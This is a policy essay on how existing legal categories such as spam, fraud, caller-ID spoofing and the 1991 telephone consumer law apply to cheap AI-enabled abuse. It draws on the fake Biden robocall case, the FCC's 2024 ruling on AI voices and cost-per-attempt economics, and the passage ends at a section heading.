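# Old enforcement categories and new AI harms: how the label decides what gets fixed

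## What an enforcement category decides, and what near-zero cost changes

An enforcement category is a class of wrongdoing, such as spam, fraud, impersonation or market manipulation, that a law, an agency or an online platform already recognises and has procedures for. When people use generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) for scam calls, fake endorsements or floods of automated posts, regulators and platforms usually place the conduct in a category older than the technology. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) describe three responses when new technology leads to conduct that fits the rules badly. Officials can stretch existing law by analogy, write new law or rethink the whole regime, and they overwhelmingly prefer the first. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200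 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but an agency handling a complaint has to use the powers it already holds.

The label on an email can determine whether a mail provider filters it or the police investigate it.

### What the label settles

An enforcement category determines the *trigger*, the fact that someone must show before the category applies. For a mail provider classifying email as spam, the trigger is that the message went to a great many people who had not asked for it. The message doesn't have to be false, so an honest advertisement for garden furniture sent this way is still spam.

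The category also decides the *unit of enforcement*, which is what enforcers count and penalise one at a time. For spam this is the message, or sometimes the account that sent it. The *duty holder*, the party that has to act, is the mail provider, since the sender is usually out of reach and the recipient can do little more than report the message. The category also affects what evidence is collected. A provider records senders' addresses, message counts and user complaints, but not how much money recipients lost, because it can block a message without knowing that. The remedy is a junk folder or a closed account, with no refund for the recipient or prison sentence for the sender.

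If a detective files the same email as fraud, the detective needs to show a false statement and an intent to profit from it. The unit becomes the victim or the payment. Police and prosecutors have to act and gather bank records and witness statements, and a successful case ends in a conviction or an order to repay. The case leaves out everyone who deleted the email unread.

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that an intervention works better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. When policymakers use an inherited category, they adopt judgments about both that people made with an earlier technology in mind.

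### The economics of one more attempt

An abuser who is in it for money will make one more attempt as long as the attempt pays. The expected gain is

gain per attempt = p·v − c − q·F

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, v is what a success brings in, c is the marginal cost (the cost of one more call, message or image), q is the chance that the attempt draws a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty. The formula leaves out fixed costs such as equipment, which matter less the more attempts share them.

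Suppose a scam works on one person in a thousand (p = 0.1%) and brings in $500 from each victim, and set the penalty term to zero for now. The scammer takes in an average of 50 cents per attempt. If each attempt costs $1 because a person has to dial and talk, the scammer loses 50 cents each time and would do better to stop. If software cuts the cost to 1 cent, the scammer earns 49 cents each time. Over a million attempts, that turns a loss of $500,000 into a profit of $490,000. The deception is no better than before, and the same wording in a fraud statute would cover it.

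Cheaper attempts also lower the break-even point. When each attempt costs $1, a scam that takes $500 from each victim has to fool one person in 500 to break even. At 1 cent, it has to fool only one in 50,000, so clumsy scams become worth running. Poorer people also become worth targeting. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the scam breaks even at $10 per victim instead of $1,000.

A million attempts at the original success rate produce 1,000 victims, whom the fraud category covers. The other 999,000 people each lose a few seconds and perhaps some willingness to answer the next unknown caller. This second kind of damage is *scale harm*, which comes from the number of acts and may be trivial or absent in each one.

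Remedies act on different terms of the formula. The table starts from the gain of 49 cents and uses invented but plausible figures.

| Remedy | Term it moves | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or takedown | Lowers p | Blocking 90% of attempts still leaves a gain of 4 cents; the gain reaches zero only at 98% |
| Fine | Raises q·F | A penalty of $1,000 per attempt removes the gain if it falls on about one attempt in 2,000 |
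| Bank control | Lowers v | Stopping or recovering half of the payments leaves 24 cents |
| Consent rule | Raises q | The enforcer has to show only that consent was missing, so the same staff can win more cases |
| Volume rule | Caps the number of attempts, and raises c for anyone who evades the cap | If an account may send 100 messages and a fresh account costs $20, c rises by 20 cents and the gain falls to 29 cents |

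A *volume rule* here means any limit on how much or how fast someone may act, whatever the content of each act. A rule that makes a bank refund the victim leaves v unchanged, since the scammer keeps the money, so it deters scams only if the bank responds by stopping more payments. The effect of a fine depends on whether it applies to the whole campaign or to each message. A single fine of $100,000 for a campaign of a million messages comes to 10 cents a message, so a scammer who is certain to pay it still makes 39 cents on each. US telephone law provides damages per call, which grow with the size of the campaign.

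At a cost of $1, the price of a phone call and the caller's time made all of these remedies unnecessary in the example.

### Spam in 2008

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how small p can get before email abuse stops paying. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) whose operators used it to send spam. They ran eight of the relay machines that carried the operators' orders to the sending computers, and rewrote some of the orders so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. This let them follow more than 469 million emails, in three campaigns, from sending to sale.

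The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails brought 28 people to the purchase page, about one for every 12 million emails. The site was a copy that took no payments, so the researchers counted a visit to that page as a sale. The 28 sales would have come to $2,731.88.

For comparison, Kanich and colleagues put the cost of postal advertising at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, with an average response rate of 2.15%. At the bottom of that range, the same mailing would have cost about $87 million. Even at the going rate for hired spam, a little under $80 per million emails, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and lost money. Storm kept sending anyway, and they suspected that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so did not pay the retail price, leaving little expense beyond a few programmers. They estimated the campaign's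 revenue at about $7,000 a day by scaling up from the roughly 1.5% of the network they could observe.

They warned against applying these rates to other campaigns, and one botnet in one spring is weak evidence for general figures. The underlying structure does apply elsewhere. A success rate that would ruin any postal business could sustain a criminal one because c was close to zero.

The same study describes how spammers adapted. When providers started blocking known spam addresses, spammers moved to hijacked computers with clean records. When providers started filtering by content, spammers varied the text of every message and sent more messages. This is *displacement*, the movement of abuse to places or methods that a rule does not cover. It is easy when attempts are cheap, because a sender can make up for a lower p by sending more.

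Email had made first contact almost free well before generative AI, but everything after the first reply still took a person's time and, often, a shared language.

### The argument for keeping the old categories

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends inheritance with few reservations: "Fraud is still fraud." On this view the wrong is the deception, whether spoken, written or visual. Dickinson's main example is the "dark pattern", a website design that manipulates customers, such as a countdown timer for a sale that has no deadline. The common law of fraud already covers outright misrepresentation of this sort, as does Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, reads the phrase to include any representation likely to mislead a reasonable consumer,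 and it need not prove intent to deceive. Dickinson treats defamation by chatbots the same way. Liability depends on a design error, or on whether a company knew of a false statement and kept publishing it, and it does not matter that software wrote the statement. The reasoning extends naturally to a cloned voice on the telephone.

Existing powers are also quick to use. Crootof and Ard note that extending an old rule is simplest for administrators, and that officials who disagree about a law's purpose can often still agree on how it applies to a new case. A new statute has to pass a legislature and then survive in court. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal judges blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, reasoning that such broad laws could chill parody and satire. In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Ball (2024) found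 that suspects in many prominent deepfake incidents already faced charges under their countries' ordinary laws.

A *technology-specific rule* is triggered by the technique used, for example making a video with AI. Dickinson objects that such rules date quickly and don't cover nearly identical conduct carried out by other means. Crootof and Ard, who don't oppose new law in general, give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act. It excluded recordings on computer hard drives because its drafters did not expect people to keep music there. Portable MP3 players copied music from hard drives, so they fell outside the Act, which was obsolete less than six years after it passed. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give similar advice for a different reason. A general-purpose model can do so many things that a regulator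 who targets the model itself can rely on little except technical properties such as size and computing power, which are poor proxies for harm. They therefore recommend rules about uses and impacts.

Dickinson goes further and doubts that legislators can ever know enough to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, or keep the largest companies from shaping those rules. One can accept the argument that rules age without sharing these doubts.

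Ball agrees that deepfakes are not a fundamentally new category of threat, but still concludes that many US states need a new law to fill gaps in existing law. Some states give people no right to control the use of their identity, some protect only public figures, many allow a lawsuit only when the misuse was commercial, and some do not cover voices. Ball would fill these gaps by punishing, after the fact, people who provably distribute deepfakes with malicious intent. In the formula, this remedy affects only q·F.

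### The argument that cost was doing part of the work

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) provides a theory for the opposing view. Law constrains behaviour alongside markets, social norms and physical difficulty. Some difficulties are deliberate, such as fences, while others are by-products of the state of technology, which Surden calls *latent structural constraints*. For a long time, people kept some anonymity in public and private life because gathering scattered records about them took too much work. No statute guaranteed this anonymity, and lawmakers had no reason to notice that they were relying on the difficulty of gathering records. When a new technology removes that difficulty, the protection can vanish suddenly, even though nobody has repealed a law.

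Surden wrote about privacy and expected the framework to apply elsewhere, naming intellectual property. Fraud fits it less well. In Surden's cases, no law prohibited the conduct because cost kept it rare, whereas fraud was always illegal and cost only kept the number of frauds within what police could handle. Scale harm fits much better. No fraud statute ever protected people from a million failed attempts, because nobody could afford to make that many.

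Crootof and Ard point out that nobody needs a rule against individuals mass-manufacturing firearms while individuals cannot do it. Once technology makes a rare act easy, a law can fall short of its purpose even if none of its wording is out of date.

Enforcement categories can also miss harms that are small but numerous. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article about surveillance, describes how lawmakers and judges in privacy cases mostly look for a harm above some threshold and treat anything below it as no violation, however many small harms there are. Any category that takes a single act or a single victim as its unit misses small harms in the same way.

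Stretching an old category can also go wrong. Courts once held spammers liable under "trespass to chattels", an old tort of interfering with someone's movable property. Crootof and Ard recount that this theory also created liability for useful web crawlers and non-commercial email. Their starkest example is the naval treaties of the 1930s, which required submarines, like surface warships, to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. Submarines have no room for passengers, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. The treaties technically still bind their parties, which shows how hard it is to get rid of a bad analogy.

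### Where the disagreement lies

Dickinson and Surden mostly address different questions. Dickinson's claim is about which conduct is wrong, while Surden's is about what kept the amount of it down. Conduct can still be fraud even when the system for dealing with fraud stops working.

When enforcers have a fixed budget, q must depend on the number of attempts. Suppose an agency can penalise 100 attempts a year, at $10,000 each. If scammers make a million attempts, q is 0.01% and the expected penalty is $1 an attempt, which is more than the gain of 49 cents. If they make 100 million attempts, the expected penalty under the same statute, fine and staffing is 1 cent, and the scam earns 48 cents an attempt. A defender of inheritance can answer that the agency then needs a bigger budget or better tools, not a new category. That is a fair answer when the harm lies in the individual frauds, but it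 doesn't address harm that comes from the total volume.

The defender can also reply that some old categories can cover a whole campaign. The Federal Trade Commission Act covers deceptive "practices" as well as "acts", so the agency need not treat every message as a separate wrong. How far this reply goes depends on the wording of each category. The Act's ban on deceptive practices still requires deception, so it does not cover a flood of messages that are true or merely worthless.

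The obvious supplement is a volume rule, and Dickinson's best objection to new law mostly doesn't apply to it. A cap on messages per account does not mention AI and would not go out of date with a particular technique. Wang and colleagues come close to this idea when they recommend that regulators reinforce the structural constraints that limit harm. But somebody has to pick the number, and Dickinson would call it a guess with the force of law. Surden also concedes that high costs always suppressed harmless and useful conduct along with the harmful kind, and that a rule that simply restored them would do so again. Hospitals and schools, for example, send bulk messages too. Surden advises aiming the replacement more narrowly than the old cost did, but such a rule would be hard to draft.

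### What practitioners report

People who do the enforcing can help answer which of these arguments matters more in practice. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) consulted experts in trust and safety, the field that polices harmful content and conduct online. Between March 2024 and January 2025, they held five six-hour workshops, one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The 43 participants, from 15 countries, wrote down and discussed their experiences with generative AI, the changes they expected within a year or two, and the ways attackers might use it. The researchers then coded the transcripts for common themes.

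Participants in every field said that generative AI had increased the volume and speed of harmful material. A child-safety expert described workloads that sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed flat, which is an example of the fixed-budget problem. Scam experts described the other half of the change since 2008, which is that the cost of a scam after the first reply has started to fall too. A romance scam needs weeks of conversation, and a person who could once keep up only a few such conversations can now oversee dashboards of chatbots that carry on many. One participant expected people who had never been fraudsters to try scamming because it had become so easy.

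Expectations of what would follow differed by field, and people working in child safety were the most alarmed. Platforms find known abuse images by matching digital fingerprints against shared lists. This worked because a limited stock, perhaps several hundred thousand images, kept recirculating, so platforms were in effect enforcing against known images. A generator can produce endless new images that are on no list. In 2023 a single viral meme led to a million reports in one day at the US clearing house for such material, and staff managed only because software could group the copies. A million different images could not be grouped that way. The procedure is failing even though the norm is among the most settled, with the material illegal in all but about ten countries.

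Scam experts were calmer. Scammers had worked at industrial scale for years, defenders already used AI against them, and participants expected the uneasy balance between the two sides to last. Election experts also thought the change might be modest, but because defenders were already losing before generative AI arrived.

The study records what informed people saw and expected, but it does not measure volumes. Each field had one group of eight to ten people, who discussed the tools of 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that the workshop design may have steered the discussion. Four of the five authors work at Google, which also hosted the workshops. The contrast between child safety and scams is still informative, because the same fall in cost had such different effects on two categories whose norms nobody disputes. Cases from telephone regulation, consumer protection, payments, financial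 markets and content moderation test both positions further, since each involves applying an old category to something that became very cheap to repeat.

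## The fake Biden robocall: one campaign, several charges

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's Democratic voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice advised them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. A federal regulator, state prosecutors and a group of voters took action over the same recording under different laws, with very different results.

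### The calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, reconstructed the events from emails, subpoenas and an interview with Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer began on the Friday by asking Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with software from the company Eleven Labs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150.

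The script used one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey", and told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voters could take part in both that election and the primary. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, less than an hour after the scheduled start, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. The audio cost about 1.6 cents a call, not counting any charge for dialling.

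The caller ID showed the personal mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Ramer and Swenson (2024) identified her as Kathy Sullivan in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*. Biden was not on the ballot, and Sullivan was treasurer of a group urging voters to write in his name. Kramer found her number in the group's federal filings. He told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer one. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing line telling listeners to call the same number if they wanted no more calls. Sullivan's phone started ringing at 6:17, and she spent that evening and the next day telling people that the message was false.

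Caller ID spoofing makes a call show a false originating number. Kramer wrongly told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. An industry group that traces illegal calls from carrier to carrier followed many of the robocalls back to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put them onto the public network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which has the same owners as Voice Broadcasting, and by 7 February Life had named Kramer. He publicly admitted his role on 26 February, three days after the magician went to the press.

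### A fine for the number on the screen

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. To prove a violation, the FCC has to show that the caller ID was misleading or inaccurate, and that the defendant knowingly caused this and intended to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

The content of the call is not part of this trigger, but the FCC used the recording as evidence of intent, along with Kramer's own remarks, such as "I don't do anything by accident." It did not have to find a voter who had stayed home, because it reads "intent to defraud" as ordinary fraud without the requirement that anyone relied on the lie. It also found that Kramer meant to harm Sullivan, because it has long treated many misdirected callbacks as a harm to the person whose number a spoofer uses.

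The FCC can fine up to $14,067 for each spoofed call, which would have come to almost $135 million for the whole campaign. Instead it started from $1,000 a call, its figure in earlier mass-spoofing cases. It doubled this because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful, then multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, for a total of $6 million. The FCC explained that checking every call can take a long time and that a fine based on a subset still punishes and deters. This is reasonable for one case, but it weakens the link between the penalty and the number of calls. If Kramer had placed a million calls and staff had still verified 3,000, he would have owed $6 a call instead of $626.

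The FCC did not base its proposed fines against Kramer and Lingo on the AI voice, according to the law firm Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024). It also did not accuse either of them of breaking the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), although it had ruled in February 2024 that the Act covers AI-generated voices. The TCPA requires consent for many automated calls.

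### Lingo and the signature on the call

Since mid-2021 the FCC has required carriers to sign the calls they send over internet-based phone networks, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo, the first carrier to handle a call attaches a digitally signed statement about the caller ID, graded A, B or C:

- **A**: the carrier can identify its customer and has verified the customer's association with the number on display.
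- **B**: the carrier can identify the customer but has not verified the number.
- **C**: the carrier has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad.

The statement travels with the call, and the carrier at the other end checks the signature and uses the grade, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious. Carriers vouch only for the number, and the later ones rely on the first to have checked it properly. Nobody in this system checks who is speaking or whether the message is true.

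Lingo put 3,978 of the calls onto the network and graded all of them A, although neither Life nor Kramer had any right to Sullivan's number. It relied on a one-page tick-box form from July 2021, in which Life certified that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers used. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls by mistake, but later said Lingo had signed them under its normal policy. Shortly before the FCC published its notice, Lingo raised its count of A-graded calls to 13,235, more than Life had reported for the whole campaign. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out. It decided that a carrier can't use a blanket form to leave all verification to its customer, and proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 verified calls.

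Lingo complained that the FCC was imposing new rules retroactively, and it had a point, because the technical standard behind the system lists a business agreement as one way a carrier may establish that a customer is entitled to use a number. One FCC commissioner voted for the notice but warned against "rulemaking through enforcement". Under that approach, a company can learn what a rule means only after being fined.

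Lingo and the FCC settled in August 2024. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo agreed to pay $1 million in four instalments and admitted the facts about how it had signed the calls. It may now give an A-level attestation only to numbers it issued itself. It must also collect documents identifying its customers for multi-line connections, and it may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls. The compliance programme lasts three years unless the FCC extends it.

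The FCC had already used a faster remedy. On 6 February 2024, 16 days after the calls, it ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told all other US carriers that if Lingo failed to act within 48 hours, they could block all of its traffic, which would threaten its whole business.

### The criminal trial

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer in May 2024 under two election laws. One makes it a felony to use misleading information to try to deter people from voting, with a prison term of three and a half to seven years. The other makes it a misdemeanour to falsely present oneself as a candidate. At his trial in June 2025, Kramer faced 11 counts of each.

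Kramer did not deny ordering the calls. According to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, he argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar. On the impersonation counts, the defence said that the message did not include Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Prosecutors described the calls as an attack on the integrity of the primary. They could point out that the national party had dropped its threat not to seat the state's delegates, so the result did count for something.

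Kramer also testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI, as he had told reporters, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

The jurors had to decide whether the suppression law covered this primary, and whether imitating Biden without naming him amounted to posing as a candidate. They acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't know which argument persuaded them, or whether they believed Kramer about his motive. Neither legal argument depended on AI, since a human impressionist reading the same script could have used both.

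### The voters' lawsuit

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three of the state's voters sued Kramer and the companies that had handled the calls. They relied on the TCPA, two state laws on political messages and the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voter intimidation. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, all three voters realised the call was fake and voted anyway. An ordinary fraud claim would not have helped them, because it requires a victim who acted on the lie.

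The plaintiffs agreed to drop Lingo from the case after its settlement with the FCC. Life and Voice Broadcasting settled in May 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), the two companies acknowledged that the calls had the potential to intimidate voters, but they did not have to pay damages. They must keep a signed document for every caller ID, use software to check that the client who signed it is the one using the number, and have an employee listen to each recording before placing any calls.

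An employee who had listened to Kramer's recording might well have stopped it. The work of checking depends on the number of recordings, not the number of calls, so this check would hardly slow someone who sends one message to a million people, but it would be a real burden on someone who uses AI to write a different message for each recipient.

Kramer never appeared in the civil case, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment. A magistrate judge considered their request in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Nobody objected, and the district judge approved the recommendations that November. The court found for the plaintiffs on all four claims and awarded each of the three voters $7,500. It also barred Kramer nationwide from running deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate voters and from spreading deceptive AI-generated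 political robocalls.

The TCPA provides fixed damages of $500 per violation, which a court can raise to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. The $7,500 award is five times that maximum, so it must combine several violations or draw on more than one of the four claims. It does not reflect money the voters lost. Kramer stayed away, so nobody argued for a lower figure.

Fixed damages let people sue over a call that only annoyed them, and most fraud laws have no equivalent. At $7,500 a call, damages for Kramer's whole campaign would have come to almost $72 million, but only three of the people called were plaintiffs, so the total was $22,500.

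### Who paid

Kramer told reporters in November 2025 that he would not pay the $22,500, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would explore further action. The FCC can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department for collection. As far as public reports show, nobody has collected either sum. Lingo's $1 million is the only penalty in the case that a defendant agreed to pay.

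### Where AI mattered

None of the federal or criminal charges required proof that a machine had produced the voice. Lingo's A grades would have been just as wrong if the calls had carried no message. The TCPA covers "artificial or prerecorded" voices, so a recording of a human mimic would also have qualified. If Kramer had used the cloned voice but displayed his own number, the FCC would have had no spoofing case.

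The use of AI affected how seriously the authorities treated the conduct. The FCC cited the misuse of voice cloning as one reason for a larger fine, and the court named AI-generated calls in its injunction.

The cloned voice also made the message more believable, but it didn't make the calls cheaper to place, because Voice Broadcasting could have dialled the same list with any recording. The case is therefore a test of deception, where Dickinson's argument that fraud is still fraud should be strongest. It is much less useful for understanding harm from volume.

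### What changed

Lingo's own rules are stricter, but suspicious calls kept passing through its network. In April 2025, eight months after the settlement, the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, sent Lingo a second and final warning. An outside firm had identified 120 suspicious calls that Lingo had carried in the previous six months. Lingo had graded all of them C, meaning they had reached it unsigned from other carriers. This is consistent both with Lingo having stopped vouching for numbers it couldn't verify and with abusers having moved to carriers that don't sign their calls. The firm's tool mostly captures suspicious calls, so the sample doesn't represent Lingo's ordinary traffic.

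The 120 calls came from 102 different numbers. The attorneys general described this as a way to avoid detection, since software that flags numbers making too many calls won't flag a number that makes only one or two. A volume rule that counts calls per number would have the same weakness.

The task force also estimated that 44.5 million robocalls impersonating Amazon or Apple between October 2021 and August 2024 were attributable to Lingo. It extrapolated this figure from a sample of recorded calls, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the 2,000 calls behind the FCC's proposed fine. Kramer's calls drew a federal investigation because of the voice and the timing, while far larger scam campaigns led mostly to trace requests and warning letters.

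The case's effect on other callers is harder to judge. A $6 million fine is huge compared with the $150 recording, but an uncollected fine adds little to the expected cost of another campaign. Kramer still had to stand trial on charges that could have brought decades in prison, which would frighten most people. Ball points out that suspects in prominent deepfake incidents already faced charges under ordinary law. That is true of Kramer, but he was acquitted. Kramer also says he ran the campaign to draw attention to AI, and the proceedings brought a lot of publicity.

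The case did not make voice cloning harder to get. Neither Eleven Labs nor the magician was a defendant in any of these proceedings. One FCC commissioner pointed out that Kramer had needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. The FCC later proposed that callers disclose AI-generated voices at the start of a call. But the Associated Press reported that by November 2025, under a new administration, the agency was showing signs of shifting towards looser regulation.

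## AI callers and the 1991 telephone law

The three New Hampshire voters who won damages over the fake Biden calls sued partly under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), and they did not have to show that the calls had fooled them. Congress passed the Act in 1991 because machines let one company call thousands of people and play them a recording for very little money. Of all the US telephone laws, the TCPA comes closest to a rule about cheap mass calling, and it ought to suit AI callers better than fraud law does. Its weakness is that it defines cheap mass calling by describing the machines that existed in 1991.

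### What the Act restricts

Section 227(b) of the Act requires callers to get the recipient's "prior express consent" before calling a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system" (an autodialer) or an "artificial or prerecorded voice." For home landlines, callers need consent only when they use such a voice. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC can grant further exemptions.

Section 227(c) covers sales calls, whatever technology the caller uses. It bars a company from making sales calls to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry or to people who have told it to stop. Someone who receives more than one such call from the same company within 12 months can sue. The rule applies only to calls that encourage a purchase, so it does not cover calls from election campaigns or pollsters.

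Section 227(b) lets recipients claim fixed damages of $500 to $1,500 for each call. State attorneys general can also sue, and the FCC can impose fines.

### Why consent suits cheap calls

Congress wrote in the Act that people at home consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". An honest reminder from a dentist therefore needs consent, just as a scam call does. The enforcer has to show what kind of voice or dialling equipment the caller used, and then the dispute is about whether the recipient had agreed to the call.

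The consent requirement also replaces some of the work that the machines eliminated. A company that wants to call a million strangers must get permission from each of them, which takes work roughly in proportion to the number of calls. A hospital that already has its patients' permission has almost no extra work. This is close to Surden's advice to replace the old burden with one that falls more on harmful conduct than on useful conduct.

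The rule also applies to deceptive calls. In 2020, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas received robocalls falsely warning that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the FCC fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, the two men behind the calls, about $5.1 million under the TCPA. Although the false warning drew the attention, the violation was playing recordings to people who had not agreed to hear them. In the Kramer case, the FCC also had to prove intent because it relied on the caller ID law.

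### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

The FCC began asking how the Act applied to AI in November 2023, two months before the New Hampshire calls. It published a unanimous ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), on 8 February 2024. Under the ruling, callers need prior consent to use an AI-generated voice, as they do for any other artificial or prerecorded voice.

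The Act does not define "artificial". The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, and it noted that a federal appeals court had described the term in 2023 as including human-sounding AI speech. If the software plays back stored speech, the voice is also prerecorded. No one who submitted comments opposed these conclusions.

Software that can hold a conversation is a harder case. A company could argue that such a program does the job of a live agent, and Section 227(b) does not require consent merely because a person is calling. The Act's history gives this argument some support. In 1991 a Senate committee complained that automated calls could interact with people only in preprogrammed ways, whereas a modern language model can answer an unexpected question.

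The FCC answered by citing its earlier decision on soundboards. A soundboard operator listens to the person on the line and replies by playing recorded clips. The FCC decided in 2020 that these calls need consent because the caller starts the call with a recording, even though a human chooses every clip. It applied the same reasoning to AI and refused to exempt technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent.

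Treating AI callers like recordings seems right if the purpose of the rule is to limit cheap calls. A conversing program is cheaper than a soundboard because it needs no operator, so it has a weaker claim to an exemption. But if the objection to robots in 1991 was that they couldn't listen, the case for treating a good conversational agent like a recording is less convincing. The FCC did not have to choose between these rationales, since it acknowledged that some AI calls may be neither deceptive nor annoying and let recipients decide whether to receive them.

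The ruling is a successful example of stretching an old category. It came less than three months after the first questions and gave state attorneys general a clear basis for suing over cloned voices without a new statute.

### How often someone has to collect

The scammer in the earlier example gains 49 cents per call before any penalty. A $500 award cancels the gain from about 1,020 calls, so awards remove the profit if recipients collect on roughly one call in a thousand. If each award is $1,500, collecting on one call in about 3,000 is enough. For a campaign of a million calls, that means 980 awards of $500 or 327 of $1,500.

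Few people sue over a single call. Of the 9,581 New Hampshire calls, three led to an award, or about one in 3,200. At $500 each, those awards would have cost an average of 16 cents per call made, too little to stop the scammer in the example. The court awarded much more, but Kramer refused to pay.

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone the caller rang. If the class includes every recipient, a million calls at $500 each come to $500 million. The lawyers' work depends much more on the number of campaigns than on the number of calls, so class actions avoid a problem that most remedies for mass abuse share, in which a fixed enforcement budget is spread over a growing number of attempts.

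Lawsuits under the 1991 law only work against defendants who can be found and have money. They can ruin a national retailer that misreads the consent rules, but they pose almost no risk to a fraud ring abroad. This matters because there are so many calls. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, has estimated that Americans receive around 50 billion robocalls a year, including wanted ones such as pharmacy reminders. If a tenth of them were illegal, collecting damages on one in a thousand illegal calls would take five million awards a year.

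That is a reason to put duties on carriers, which are easier to find than their customers. Besides signing calls, carriers must file plans in an FCC database describing how they keep illegal robocalls off their networks. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company not listed there. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies over defective filings. Removing one carrier can stop any number of calls without anyone having to prove a violation in each. It also stops the carrier's lawful calls, and the owners of a removed company can try to register another one.

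### Dialling machines after *Duguid*

The autodialer rule came closest to regulating call volume directly, but court rulings have greatly narrowed it. Facebook texted people when someone tried to log in to their accounts from a new device. Noah Duguid received these alerts although he had never had a Facebook account, and he could not make them stop. He sued, arguing that Facebook's system was an autodialer because it stored phone numbers and contacted them automatically.

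The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can dial phone numbers and can "store or produce" them "using a random or sequential number generator". Duguid's case depended on whether the words about the number generator apply to storing numbers as well as producing them. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Facebook and held that they apply to both. The majority relied on grammar and on Congress's concerns that random dialling could reach emergency lines and that sequential dialling could tie up every line in an office at once. It added that Duguid's reading would classify virtually every modern mobile phone as an autodialer.

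The justices also addressed the complaint that number generators were becoming obsolete, saying the Court could not rewrite the Act to update it for modern technology.

A campaign that works from a list of stored numbers can now avoid the autodialer rule. Lists are easy to get, and they are better than random numbers because they let a caller choose whom to target. The number of calls doesn't matter, so a company can dial ten million listed numbers and connect each person who answers to a human agent without needing consent under Section 227(b).

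Both triggers in Section 227(b) are technology-specific, but they have aged very differently. The word "artificial" describes a call without a person speaking, so it covered voice cloning decades before anyone could clone a voice. The autodialer definition names a mechanism, which callers could stop using. Dickinson's warning that rules about techniques become outdated quickly applies to the autodialer definition but not to "artificial", which suggests that much depends on how a rule is drafted.

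### Courts without the FCC's guidance

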